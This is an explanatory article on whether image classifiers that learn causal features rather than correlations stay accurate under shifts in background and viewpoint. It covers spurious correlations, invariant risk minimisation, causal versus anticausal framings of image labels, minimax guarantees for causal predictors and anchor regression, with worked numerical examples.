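# Learning Correlations or Learning Causes: Which Gives Robust Prediction When Background and Viewpoint Change?

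## What is the difference between learning correlations and learning causes?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train it on labeled photographs rather than writing down what a cow looks like. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This is learning from correlations, because the finished model can use anything in the photographs that improves the match, including things that have nothing to do with the animal. Causal approaches try to keep only the relationships that still hold when conditions change.

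*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a model learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture, and most of the camels stand on desert sand. The model can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The example is based on earlier work with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach", and in one case "mammal", but never "cow".

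### How ordinary training picks up the grass

Such a model is doing what it was trained to do. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), scores how wrong the model's answer is on each training example, averages those scores over the whole training set, and selects the model with the lowest average. A correct answer of "cow" counts the same whether the model relied on the horns or the grass. If nine in ten cows stand on grass, a rule about grass removes most of the error.

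The usual way of handling data makes this hard to notice. Developers merge and shuffle all their data before splitting it into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same mixture of scenes and the grass rule scores well on both. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling also destroys evidence. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on pasture, and 90% in pictures from another. Comparing the two countries' pictures shows that the link between cows and pasture varies, but once the pictures are merged, only a single strong correlation is visible.

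It is less obvious why a model would use the grass when the animal's shape alone determines the label. One explanation is that shape is often only partly informative, so the background adds information. Another is that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of lowering the error, tends to find simple features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that neither condition is needed. They built tasks in which the reliable feature fully determines the label and is easy to use, and ordinary training still produced models that relied on the unreliable one. They traced this to two imbalances that the correlation creates in the training data. The first is geometric and affects even a linear classifier trained indefinitely. The second is statistical and matters because real training stops after a finite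 time. When neither imbalance was present, their linear models did not use the unreliable feature. In a test with handwritten digits, they strengthened the correlation between the label and a stand-in for background colour during training, then reversed it at test time. Accuracy fell further when the training correlation had been stronger.

Larger training sets have not eliminated the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web, tends to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" when there are railway tracks in the background, whatever the object. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 errors of this type, such as mistaking a person walking with ski poles for a skier, and used them to test 15 models that answer questions about images. The best model scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected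 from random guessing, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The scores were low partly because the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes and the test included only cases in which the misleading feature lowered at least one model's score by 30 points. The results show that these errors exist in models of 2025, but give little indication of how often a user would encounter one.

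An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as a single location, hospital or camera. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data the model meets later. A *nuisance factor* changes the image but not the correct label. The main ones here are background, viewpoint and lighting. Beery and colleagues, who worked with automatic wildlife cameras, also list motion blur, camouflage and bushes in front of the animal.

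A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not hold across the environments of interest. Statisticians instead call any correlation that is not causal spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that fits only the statisticians' definition. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight and tides are correlated even though moonlight does not cause tides. This correlation is very dependable, and a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

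### Causes, effects and interventions

To work out which links will survive a change, one needs an account of how the data came about. A *structural causal model* gives that account as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation produces the variable from its direct causes, which are its *parents*, and some random noise. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use lung cancer as an example. Smoking raises the risk of the disease, and the disease makes patients lose weight. Reduced to its skeleton, the model reads:

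- smoking ← noise
- cancer ← f(smoking, noise)
- weight loss ← g(cancer, noise)

The arrows run from cause to effect. If the goal is to predict cancer, smoking is a causal parent of the target, and weight loss is an *anticausal* feature because it is an effect of the target. An *intervention* changes the equation for one variable, either by setting the variable to a constant or by altering its function or noise, and leaves the other equations as they were.

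Both smoking and weight loss help to predict cancer. If the health service extends screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked, doctors will find some tumours earlier, when patients are less ill, and the average weight loss among cancer patients will change. In the causal graph that Butler and colleagues draw, the new policy alters only g. A model that relies on weight loss now uses an outdated association between weight loss and cancer, although the equation for cancer has not changed.

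Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind of chain. The cause X₁ has variance 10, the target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 10, and the effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Fitting Y to both features gives roughly 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂. Nearly all the weight goes to X₂ because it differs from Y only by a small amount of noise. In training conditions, this fit has an average squared error of 0.91, while the rule that uses only the cause has an error of 10, about eleven times as large.

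If the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y double, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ become 0.05 and 0.95, but the causal rule is still "predict X₁". If we instead intervene in the original system and hold X₂ at zero, the two-feature model's error rises to about 18, while the causal rule's stays at 10. If we hold X₂ at a million, the two-feature model is wrong by about 900,000.

Effects can sometimes be a safe basis for prediction. If only the prevalence of a disease changes, the disease still produces symptoms in the same way, and Butler and colleagues note that a model of the symptoms then remains usable, though less efficient. Predicting from causes is also not always safe. Butler and colleagues note that age, occupation and social position confound the link between smoking and lung cancer. If those factors go unrecorded and differ between two populations, the observed link can differ too.

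Some features help predict an outcome without being its cause or effect. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, describe a hospital that screens for meningitis. Smoking is a risk factor for meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. When the records omit smoking, a beta blocker prescription helps predict meningitis, but how much it helps depends on the hospital's prescribing policy. Grass seems more like the beta blockers than like smoking or weight loss, although researchers disagree about what causes what in an image.

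### Why one pool of data cannot settle the question

Data from a single source, however plentiful, generally can't show which links are stable. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues give the example that European countries with more storks tend to have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might drive both. All three models can produce the same observations of storks and births, but only the first implies that releasing more storks would lead to more births. With more than two variables, the pattern of dependences sometimes narrows the choice, given further assumptions.

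Prediction has the same problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, which can stand for a digit's shape and colour. In one process, the label depends on the shape, and the colour depends on the label to a degree that varies by environment. In the other process, shape and colour swap roles. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each feature agrees with the label.

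| Process and data | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Label follows shape, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Label follows shape, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Label follows colour, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Label follows colour, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, both environments merged | 75% | 85% |

Each combination of shape, colour and label has the same probability in both merged datasets. An algorithm that receives only the merged data therefore cannot tell the two processes apart, and whatever it picks will be wrong for one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example, since under broad conditions some other process with different stable features yields the same joint distribution. If the environments are kept separate, the stable feature is the one whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment.

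They checked this on coloured digits, with test data in which the unstable link was reversed. EIIL, a method that infers environments from merged data, reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which compares environments and was given the true split, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively. EIIL in effect assumes that shape is the stable feature, which was true of only one of the datasets. Such assumptions can replace environment labels, as can a time stamp or a location on each example, but the merged data alone are not enough.

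### Two ways for conditions to change

In a *correlation shift*, the nuisance factor takes values that appeared in training, but its link with the label weakens, vanishes or reverses, as when cows no longer tend to appear on grass. In a *diversity shift*, the test inputs include values that never appeared in training, such as a view of a cow from directly overhead. The two shifts may need different remedies. A model that does not use the ground to identify cows is unaffected when they appear on a beach, but that does not help it recognise a cow from above.

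In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) expressed the distinction as two quantities. Here p denotes probabilities in training, q denotes probabilities in the test, and z is a value of some feature that does not determine the label.

- Diversity shift covers the values that occur in only one of the two datasets. It is half the sum of |p(z) − q(z)| over those values.
- Correlation shift covers the values that occur in both. For each one, add up |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| over all labels y and multiply by √(p(z)·q(z)). Half the sum of the results is the correlation shift.

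Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the pictures in both the training and test sets are green and half are sandy. From training to test, the share of cows falls from 90% to 10% in the green pictures and rises from 10% to 90% in the sandy ones. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If the test pictures all show snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. *Covariate shift*, an older term, means that the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input does not. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a more general form of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable tied to both the feature and the label.

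A change of background can be either a correlation shift or a diversity shift. Ye and colleagues estimated both for common test datasets. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label flips between training and test. Diversity shift dominated in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures from different sites. Most of the specialised training methods they tried beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups of datasets, so success against one kind of shift is weak evidence of success against the other.

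### Three measures of robustness

"Robust" is ambiguous too, and two reasonable readings can rank the same models in opposite orders. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model's *accuracy in new conditions* is one point higher, so it would be slightly better to use there. The first has the smaller *drop in accuracy*, 5 points against 14, and Taori and colleagues call it the more robust.

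A model can easily achieve a small drop by predicting poorly everywhere. A program that tosses a coin to choose between "cow" and "camel" is right about half the time on any background. In the numerical chain above, a rule that uses no features and always predicts the average is perfectly invariant, but its error is 20.

Milder versions occur in practice. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as accuracy on the shifted test beyond what ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve, and *relative robustness* as how much a technique changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted test. They evaluated models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate distortions. This training made the models steadier but less accurate on a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points,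 but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for one common architecture.

The third measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and nuisance factor in the test data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains. Worst-group accuracy suits correlation shift, but it doesn't measure performance on a camera angle that appears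 in none of the groups.

Even within one experiment, the conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife-camera pictures, and it made errors on 19.06% of images from familiar sites and 41.04% from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap between familiar and new sites shrank by about half, from 22 percentage points to 11, but it grew in relative terms. With the full pictures, the error rate was 115% higher at new sites than at familiar ones, and with the cropped pictures it was 140% higher.

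## What counts as a cause when the input is an image?

In the lung cancer example, smoking, cancer and weight loss are separate variables, and few people dispute which causes which. An image classifier receives only a grid of pixels. Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the pixels, the pixels cause the label, or something else causes both, so they also disagree about which features of a picture count as causal.

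### The object produces the pixels

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) divides prediction tasks into causal ones, where the input X is a cause of the target Y, and anticausal ones, where X is an effect of Y. It classes handwritten digit recognition as anticausal. Someone intends to write a 7, and the intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image of a 7 on the paper. On this account, the label is the writer's intention, which precedes the image.

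The causal direction matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, the process that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. For example, people form their 7s the same way whether they write many or few. When the mix of digits changes, the probability of an image given the digit, P(X|Y), should therefore stay the same, but the probability of the digit given the image, P(Y|X), which a classifier estimates, will generally change.

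Suppose people write 30% of 7s and 10% of 1s as the same ambiguous stroke. If the two digits are equally common, the stroke has a 75% chance of being a 7. If 1s are nine times as common as 7s, the chance falls to 25%, even though people write each digit the same way as before. For anticausal tasks, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore advise modelling P(X|Y) first and then using Bayes' rule to combine it with the frequency of each digit.

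Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built classifiers of this design from modern image and text generators and reached state-of-the-art results on five standard tests of distribution shift. Their explanation is that a model that must account for the whole image has to learn all its features, while an ordinary classifier can rely mainly on the spurious ones. This explanation does not depend on the direction of causation, so the results are weak evidence that recognition is anticausal.

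Unlabelled data offer a more direct check. If X causes Y, then under the same independence assumption, extra examples of X without labels contain no information about how to predict Y. If Y causes X, they may help. Schölkopf and colleagues used their own judgement to sort datasets into causal and anticausal, then re-analysed published results on predicting numerical targets. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that unlabelled pictures often improve image classifiers too, which counts against treating the image purely as a cause of the label. But Schölkopf and colleagues expect the same benefit when a hidden factor causes both X and Y, so this evidence cannot show that the label causes the image.

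### The annotator reads the pixels

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented conversation between two graduate students, Irma and Eric. Irma repeats the argument that digit recognition is anticausal, meaning that the label causes the image. Eric disagrees. He says that in most supervised learning, people look at finished pictures and write down what they see, and the machine learns to imitate them, so the label is an effect of the pixels. Several people often label the same picture, which makes the label nearly a fixed function of the image. If annotators work the same way in every environment, P(Y|X) is stable. Irma infers that ordinary training "has great chances of succeeding" on such problems, and that this explains its good record.

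An annotator would correctly label the picture of the cow on the beach, so a stable rule exists. The probability of "cow" given the whole picture is stable, but the probability given only a green background is not, and ordinary training can still settle on the green rule. Schölkopf and colleagues likewise warn that, in causal prediction with finite data, training may favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common and badly elsewhere.

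Eric and Irma accept this. They expect ordinary training to have trouble when environments contain very different images, when examples are scarce, or when the model is too limited to express the right rule. Eric adds that if some available model makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training could find it, but only with data from very many environments. So the annotation argument gives good reason to think there is a stable rule to learn, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will learn it.

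*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* objects that classifiers often learn mappings that are unstable across domains and easy to fool with small distortions, which seems to conflict with the annotation view. This is a fair objection to Irma's optimism but a poor one to Eric's claim about causes, because a classifier that fails on beach images has failed to copy the annotators' rule, which may not have changed.

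The coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues use to test their method do not fit Eric's description. They flipped a quarter of the shape-based labels at random, then chose colours based on the resulting labels. The colour is therefore an effect of the label, and no annotator looked at the coloured picture. The dataset is built so that P(Y|X) changes between environments, so the failure of ordinary training on it is weak evidence of how such training would do on photographs that people have labelled by eye.

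Part of the dispute comes from using "label" for both the real animal and the name a person gives it. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) draws the cow and camel example with an arrow from the animal to the pixels, and treats human naming of the animal as a different causal process. Both descriptions can be true of the same photograph. When pictures are clear and annotators are careful, the animal and the name almost always agree, so it is easy to miss that the animal comes before the picture and the name comes after it.

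### Would editing the picture change the label?

In Irma's example, the input is an X-ray and the target is the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. The laboratory gets that result by examining tissue, not from the X-ray.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) turn this contrast into a practical test. The image causes the label if digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. In their skin lesion example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph and records "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant". The dermatologist might have recorded something else if the photograph had been edited, so predicting that label is causal. Editing the photograph would not change a biopsy result, which stands in for the disease that gave the lesion its appearance. Predicting the biopsy result is therefore anticausal, even though both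 tasks may use the same photographs.

The two labels are vulnerable to different changes. If melanoma becomes more common among a clinic's patients, a given appearance becomes more likely to mean cancer, just as the ambiguous stroke became more likely to mean 1. The dermatologist's label for that photograph need not change, but a clinic with different labelling habits might label it differently. A model trained on visual judgements also learns their mistakes. Castro and colleagues make this point about tumour outlines that radiologists draw by hand on brain scans. A model trained on these outlines learns to draw as the radiologists do, and the results may not match the true anatomy.

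Sometimes the test gives no clear answer. A label taken from a radiologist's report looks like an effect of the scan, but the radiologist may also have read the patient's blood tests. The choice of patients can also complicate the answer. Doctors usually biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions does not represent skin lesions in general.

In recent work on text, whether a task counts as causal or anticausal is still a matter of judgement. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) treat the topic of a news article as an effect of its words, but the genre of a film as a cause of the words in its plot description. One could equally say that the topic of an article causes its words, since a journalist sets out to write about sport and chooses words to suit. They added misleading features to three text datasets in three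 ways, and reversed the features' link to the label at test time. Invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, regardless of causal direction, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. However, they kept class proportions equal across environments, and their argument that the method works on anticausal tasks requires stable proportions.

### A hidden cause behind both

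A third position is that neither the image nor the label causes the other. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes that hidden "nature variables" produce both. If annotators make few errors, the label is a good stand-in for those variables and the problem looks anticausal. If the image captures them almost perfectly, the problem looks causal. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) makes a similar proposal and gives the positions and shapes of a character's strokes as an example of the hidden factors. It argues, among other things, that the label does not cause the image because changing the label on a file does not change the picture.

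Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, draw a more detailed graph, which separates the object from its surroundings. Its variables are the image X, the label Y, the nuisance factors Z (such as background and viewpoint), a source F of the object's own features, and a hidden confounder C. The arrows are:

- C → Z and C → Y: the confounder affects both the nuisance factors and the label.
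- Z → X and F → X: the nuisance factors and the object's features together form the image.
- X → Y: the image leads to the label.

Their example is a ladle, which often appears in photographs with a hand holding it. They argue that the hand does not make the object a ladle, so something else must produce any link between hands and the label "ladle". To check for such links in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained one network to estimate nuisance factors from a picture and another to predict the label from those estimates alone. The predictions were up to eight times as accurate as chance. The first network takes the whole picture as input, so its estimates may also contain some information about the object.

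The graph shows what an intervention on Z would achieve. If someone sets the background and viewpoint without regard to C, the arrow from C to Z disappears, and the remaining association between image and label is causal. Mao and colleagues approximate this intervention by using an image generator to alter the background and viewpoint of training pictures.

Several of the arrows can be challenged. If the label is the real object, X → Y should be reversed. If the label is an annotator's answer, X → Y can stay, but C → Y may be wrong, because C can affect the answer of an annotator who sees only the picture only through that picture. C → Y could still hold if the label also reflects something outside the picture, such as the search term that retrieved the photograph.

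Concluding that a confounder must exist also requires ruling out other explanations, such as a selection effect, which can create a correlation without any common cause. Mao and colleagues assume there is no selection effect, but Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link between cows and pasture to bias in which pictures were selected for the dataset.

The graph also seems to be missing an arrow from C to F. Nothing connects the two, which implies that the object's features are statistically independent of the background. Cow shapes would then be as common on sand as on grass, but the problem arises because they are more common on grass. Adding the arrow would fix this. The case for varying the background while holding the object fixed would still hold, because doing so breaks the link between background and object whatever created it.

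### Changing the picture or changing the scene

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) formally defines the visual cause of a behaviour T that follows an image, such as a person's answer to a question about it. Two images belong to the same causal class if T has the same probability after we change the pixels to produce either image and leave everything else in the world alone. The visual cause of T is the variable that records which causal class an image belongs to.

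They illustrate this with two hidden coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. T is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also when the first coin landed heads. The vertical bar therefore predicts T, because it shows how the first coin landed. Painting a vertical bar into the image does not change how the coin landed, so it has no effect on T. The figures below are invented to fit this description.

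| Bars in the image | Probability of T when the image arises naturally | Probability of T when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 35% |
| Vertical only | 60% | 35% |
| Horizontal only | 40% | 65% |
| Both | 90% | 65% |

With these figures, the vertical bar is the better predictor, at 50 percentage points against 30 for the horizontal bar, but only the horizontal bar is a visual cause. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a *spurious correlate*.

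Whether a feature is a visual cause depends on the target. Moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, but seeing the needle may cause someone to pack an umbrella. Similarly, an X-ray contains no visual cause of a biopsy result, however well it predicts one, because editing the image would not change the result. A cow's horns are a visual cause of the annotator's label if painting them out would change it. Grass usually is not, but if the animal is a distant blur, annotators may rely on the pasture, and replacing it with sand might change their label.

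Chalupka and colleagues agree with Eric about ordinary vision datasets, which they call "already causal data" because people assign the labels in an experimental setting. But existing labels do not show how people would respond to images outside the dataset. In an experiment with the bars, a network learned to switch T on or off by making small changes to an image. It failed in almost 40% of attempts at first, and in about 6% after twenty rounds of testing the altered images and retraining on the results.

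In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) define causes by what would happen if the scene in front of the camera changed. Removing a bridge would also remove the car on it, but removing the car would leave the bridge in place, so the bridge is a cause of the car's presence. They call a feature causal if it causes the object to be present and anticausal if the object's presence causes it. Separately, they call a feature an object feature if the network detects it mostly inside the box drawn around the object, and a context feature if the network detects it mostly outside.

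The distinction between object and context features does not match the distinction between causal and anticausal features. Wheels are object features, and they are anticausal because the car's presence brings them into the scene. Asphalt and the car's shadow are both context features, but asphalt is causal, since cars tend to be where roads are, while the shadow is anticausal. Anyone who followed this terminology and kept only the causal features would keep the asphalt and discard the wheels. Lopez-Paz's doctoral thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), adds to the confusion by equating the causes of the object's presence with the causes of its class label. The wheels would normally be among the causes of an annotator's label.

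Lopez-Paz and colleagues looked for a statistical relationship between whether a feature is causal or anticausal and whether it belongs to the object or its context. They trained a network on artificial data to tell cause from effect in a scatterplot, and it was right on 79% of a standard set of real cause-and-effect pairs. They then applied it to 512 image features and 20 kinds of object, and selected the most causal and most anticausal 1% of features for each kind. For all 20 kinds, the anticausal features depended more on the object's pixels than the causal features did. The researchers found no consistent relationship for context features.

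They put the odds of getting the first result by chance at about one in a million. That calculation treats the 20 results as independent, although they share features and many pictures. The top 1% of the 512 features is also only about five features, and when they used the top 20%, the pattern held for 16 of the 20 kinds of object. When they applied the method to pairs of objects, the strongest relationships included "bus causes car" and "television causes chair", which are hard to interpret as statements about real scenes. The experiment supports the idea that anticausal features tend to lie on the object, but the method does not reliably sort individual features.

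For robust prediction, it matters more that a relationship is stable than which variable causes which. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what causes what in the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, yet the law holds across experiments. From here on, a *causal feature* of an image means a feature of the object itself whose link to the label survives a change of scene. A cow's horns qualify, while grass, asphalt and shadows do not. Some features of the object also fail to qualify. For example, if every cow in the training pictures comes from a farm that uses yellow ear tags, the tags will not help to recognise cows on a farm that does not use them.

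## Why should a predictor built on causes stay accurate when conditions change?

In the lung cancer example, wider screening changed how much weight patients had lost by diagnosis, but not how smoking causes cancer. The case for causal prediction generalises from examples like this. The theory is clearest when the variables are already separate, as in a table of patient records. Applying it to images requires further assumptions.

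### The invariance argument

The target is generated by the equation Y ← f(parents, noise), where the noise is independent of the parents. For given values of the parents, only f and the noise determine how likely each value of Y is. An intervention on any variable other than Y changes neither of them, so the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same, and so does the best prediction of Y from its parents. This includes interventions on the parents themselves, which change how often each combination of parent values occurs but not how Y responds to it.

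Bühlmann (2018) states this as a proposition in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The reverse, inferring a cause from a stable relationship, needs more assumptions. It is the basis of invariant causal prediction, which looks for causes by comparing environments.

Even when the proposition holds, predictions from the parents may be inaccurate, because the parents may carry little information about Y. Other features may also be safe to use. If the equation for an effect of Y stays the same, a rule that combines the effect with the parents is as stable as one that uses the parents alone, and usually more accurate.

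### Why causes give the lowest worst-case error

A prediction rule's worst-case error is its largest average squared error across all the environments that could arise. The *minimax* rule is the one with the smallest worst-case error. If the possible environments include every intervention on variables other than Y, the minimax rule predicts Y from its causal parents alone. In a linear model, the rule's weights are the parents' coefficients in the equation for Y.

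*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this result by constructing a bad environment for each competing rule. The proof starts with any environment and any rule that uses features other than the parents. It keeps the joint distribution of Y and its parents but draws the other features at random, independently of both. The causal rule ignores those features, so its error does not change. The competing rule's error cannot be lower, because the other features now carry no information about Y and the causal rule already makes the best use of the parents. Since this works from any starting environment, the competing rule's worst-case error is at least as high as the causal rule's.

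If interventions can set the features to any values, every other rule has a larger error than the causal rule under some intervention. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives a short proof. A rule that differs from the causal one must make a different prediction for some combination of feature values. An intervention that sets the features to those values makes that rule's squared error larger than the causal rule's by the square of the difference between their predictions.

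The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The data include all the parents of Y.** An unrecorded cause does no harm if it is independent of the recorded ones and its distribution stays the same, because it then acts as part of the noise.
- **The equation for Y does not change.** Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot test this for an environment nobody has seen. Arjovsky and colleagues relax it slightly, letting the amount of noise in Y vary within a finite range, because this does not alter the best prediction from the parents.
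- **The shifts may be arbitrarily large.** The invariance argument does not need this assumption, but the claim that no other rule has a lower worst-case error does.

### A worked example

The numerical chain from earlier shows what the guarantee is worth and what it costs:

- X₁ ← noise with variance 10
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance 10
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The causal rule predicts that Y equals X₁. It is wrong by exactly the noise in Y, so its average squared error is 10.

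Least squares on both features treats X₁ as a measurement of Y with error variance 10 and X₂ as a measurement with error variance 1. It weights them in proportion to 1/10 and 1, which gives 1/11 for X₁ and 10/11 for X₂. Substituting the equations into this rule gives an error of 1/11 of the noise in Y minus 10/11 of the noise in X₂. The mean squared error is (10 + 100)/121, or about 0.91.

X₁ does not appear in that expression, so a change in its distribution hurts neither rule. The two-feature rule is vulnerable to changes in how Y produces X₂. If the noise in X₂ has variance v, the rule's error is (10 + 100v)/121, which reaches the other rule's error of 10 only when v is 12. The two-feature rule would therefore still be the better choice if the noise variance grew tenfold.

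The two-feature rule does much worse if the relationship between X₂ and Y reverses. If X₂ becomes minus Y plus noise, the rule's error is (20·X₁ + 21·noise in Y − 10·noise in X₂)/11, and its mean squared error is (4,000 + 4,410 + 100)/121, or about 70. The table compares the two rules with their training weights.

| Equation for X₂ after training | Two-feature rule's error | Causal rule's error |
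|---|---|---|
| Y + noise of variance 1 (no change) | 0.91 | 10 |
| Y + noise of variance 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Y + noise of variance 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Y + noise of variance 20 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Half of Y + noise of variance 1 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Noise of variance 1 only | 19.1 | 10 |
| Minus Y + noise of variance 1 | 70.3 | 10 |

The causal rule's error stays constant, but under mild shifts it is higher than the error of the rule that uses both features. X₂'s coefficient on Y has to fall from 1 to about 0.3 before the causal rule does better. Whether the causal rule is worth its higher error in training conditions depends on how likely such severe shifts are.

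Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also look at average error across environments, letting the coefficient that links Y to its effect vary at random from one environment to the next. If the coefficient averages zero, the causal rule's expected error is no higher than that of a least-squares fit to the pooled data. Otherwise, the causal rule is guaranteed a lower expected error only when the coefficient varies enough. In the chain above, if the coefficient continues to average 1, its training value, the causal rule has the lower expected error only when the coefficient's standard deviation exceeds about 0.74, which is large relative to that average.

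### When a common cause is missing from the data

Hidden confounding violates the first assumption. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The variable A is −1 or 1 with equal probability and could record which of two batches an observation came from. The variable H is unmeasured, and every noise term has variance 1.

- H ← noise
- X ← A + H + noise
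- Y ← X + 2H + noise

X is the only recorded parent of Y, and its coefficient is 1, but least squares regression of Y on X gives a weight of 5/3. The weight is too large because H tends to be high when X is high, and H also raises Y. If something outside the system then raises X, H does not rise with it, and the extra 2/3 causes error. Choosing the right feature was not enough, because the relationship between X and Y in the training data was not purely causal.

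The variable A can be used to find the causal coefficient because it affects X but has no direct effect on H or Y. Economists would call such a variable an *instrument*. The averages of X and Y both differ by 2 between the two batches, so the causal coefficient is the ratio of these differences, 2/2 = 1.

Even a known causal coefficient does not always predict best. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) work out when it does, allowing for hidden confounders H. The causal function has the lowest worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions removes the dependence of the predictors X on H. In linear models, it also does if the interventions create unlimited variation in X in every direction. If neither condition holds, another function may have a lower worst-case error.

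If a function's worst case is at least as good as the causal function's, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of everything in the equation for Y other than X. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a function tuned to one set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case within that set, but can do worse if the real interventions fall outside it.

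The causal rule has no such protection when the hidden variable H shifts. Suppose H rises by 2 in the example and nothing else changes. The causal rule does not account for H, so its error rises from 5 to 21. The least-squares rule captures some of the change through X, and its error rises from 3.7 to 10.8. The causal rule has the higher error for every size of shift in H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ordering in their own example and conclude that direct causal effects do not protect against arbitrary perturbations.

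### Anchor regression as a compromise for limited shifts

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for shifts that are real but bounded. It needs a variable, the *anchor*, that nothing else in the system influences and that records where the data's variation comes from, such as the batch, the location or the period. For any candidate rule, the method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder. It then chooses the weights that minimise

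average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by the anchor)².

With two batches, the part of the error explained by the anchor is the average error within each batch, so γ sets how heavily the method penalises a rule whose predictions are too high in one batch and too low in the other. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method pushes the average error in every batch towards zero. If the anchor is a valid instrument, the weights then approach the causal coefficients.

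The main theorem shows that, in a linear model, the penalised error equals the rule's worst-case error over a set of shifts. These shifts move the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, and their squared size is at most γ times the anchor's average squared effect. Anchor regression therefore minimises the worst-case error over shifts of limited size, while the causal rule minimises it over shifts of any size.

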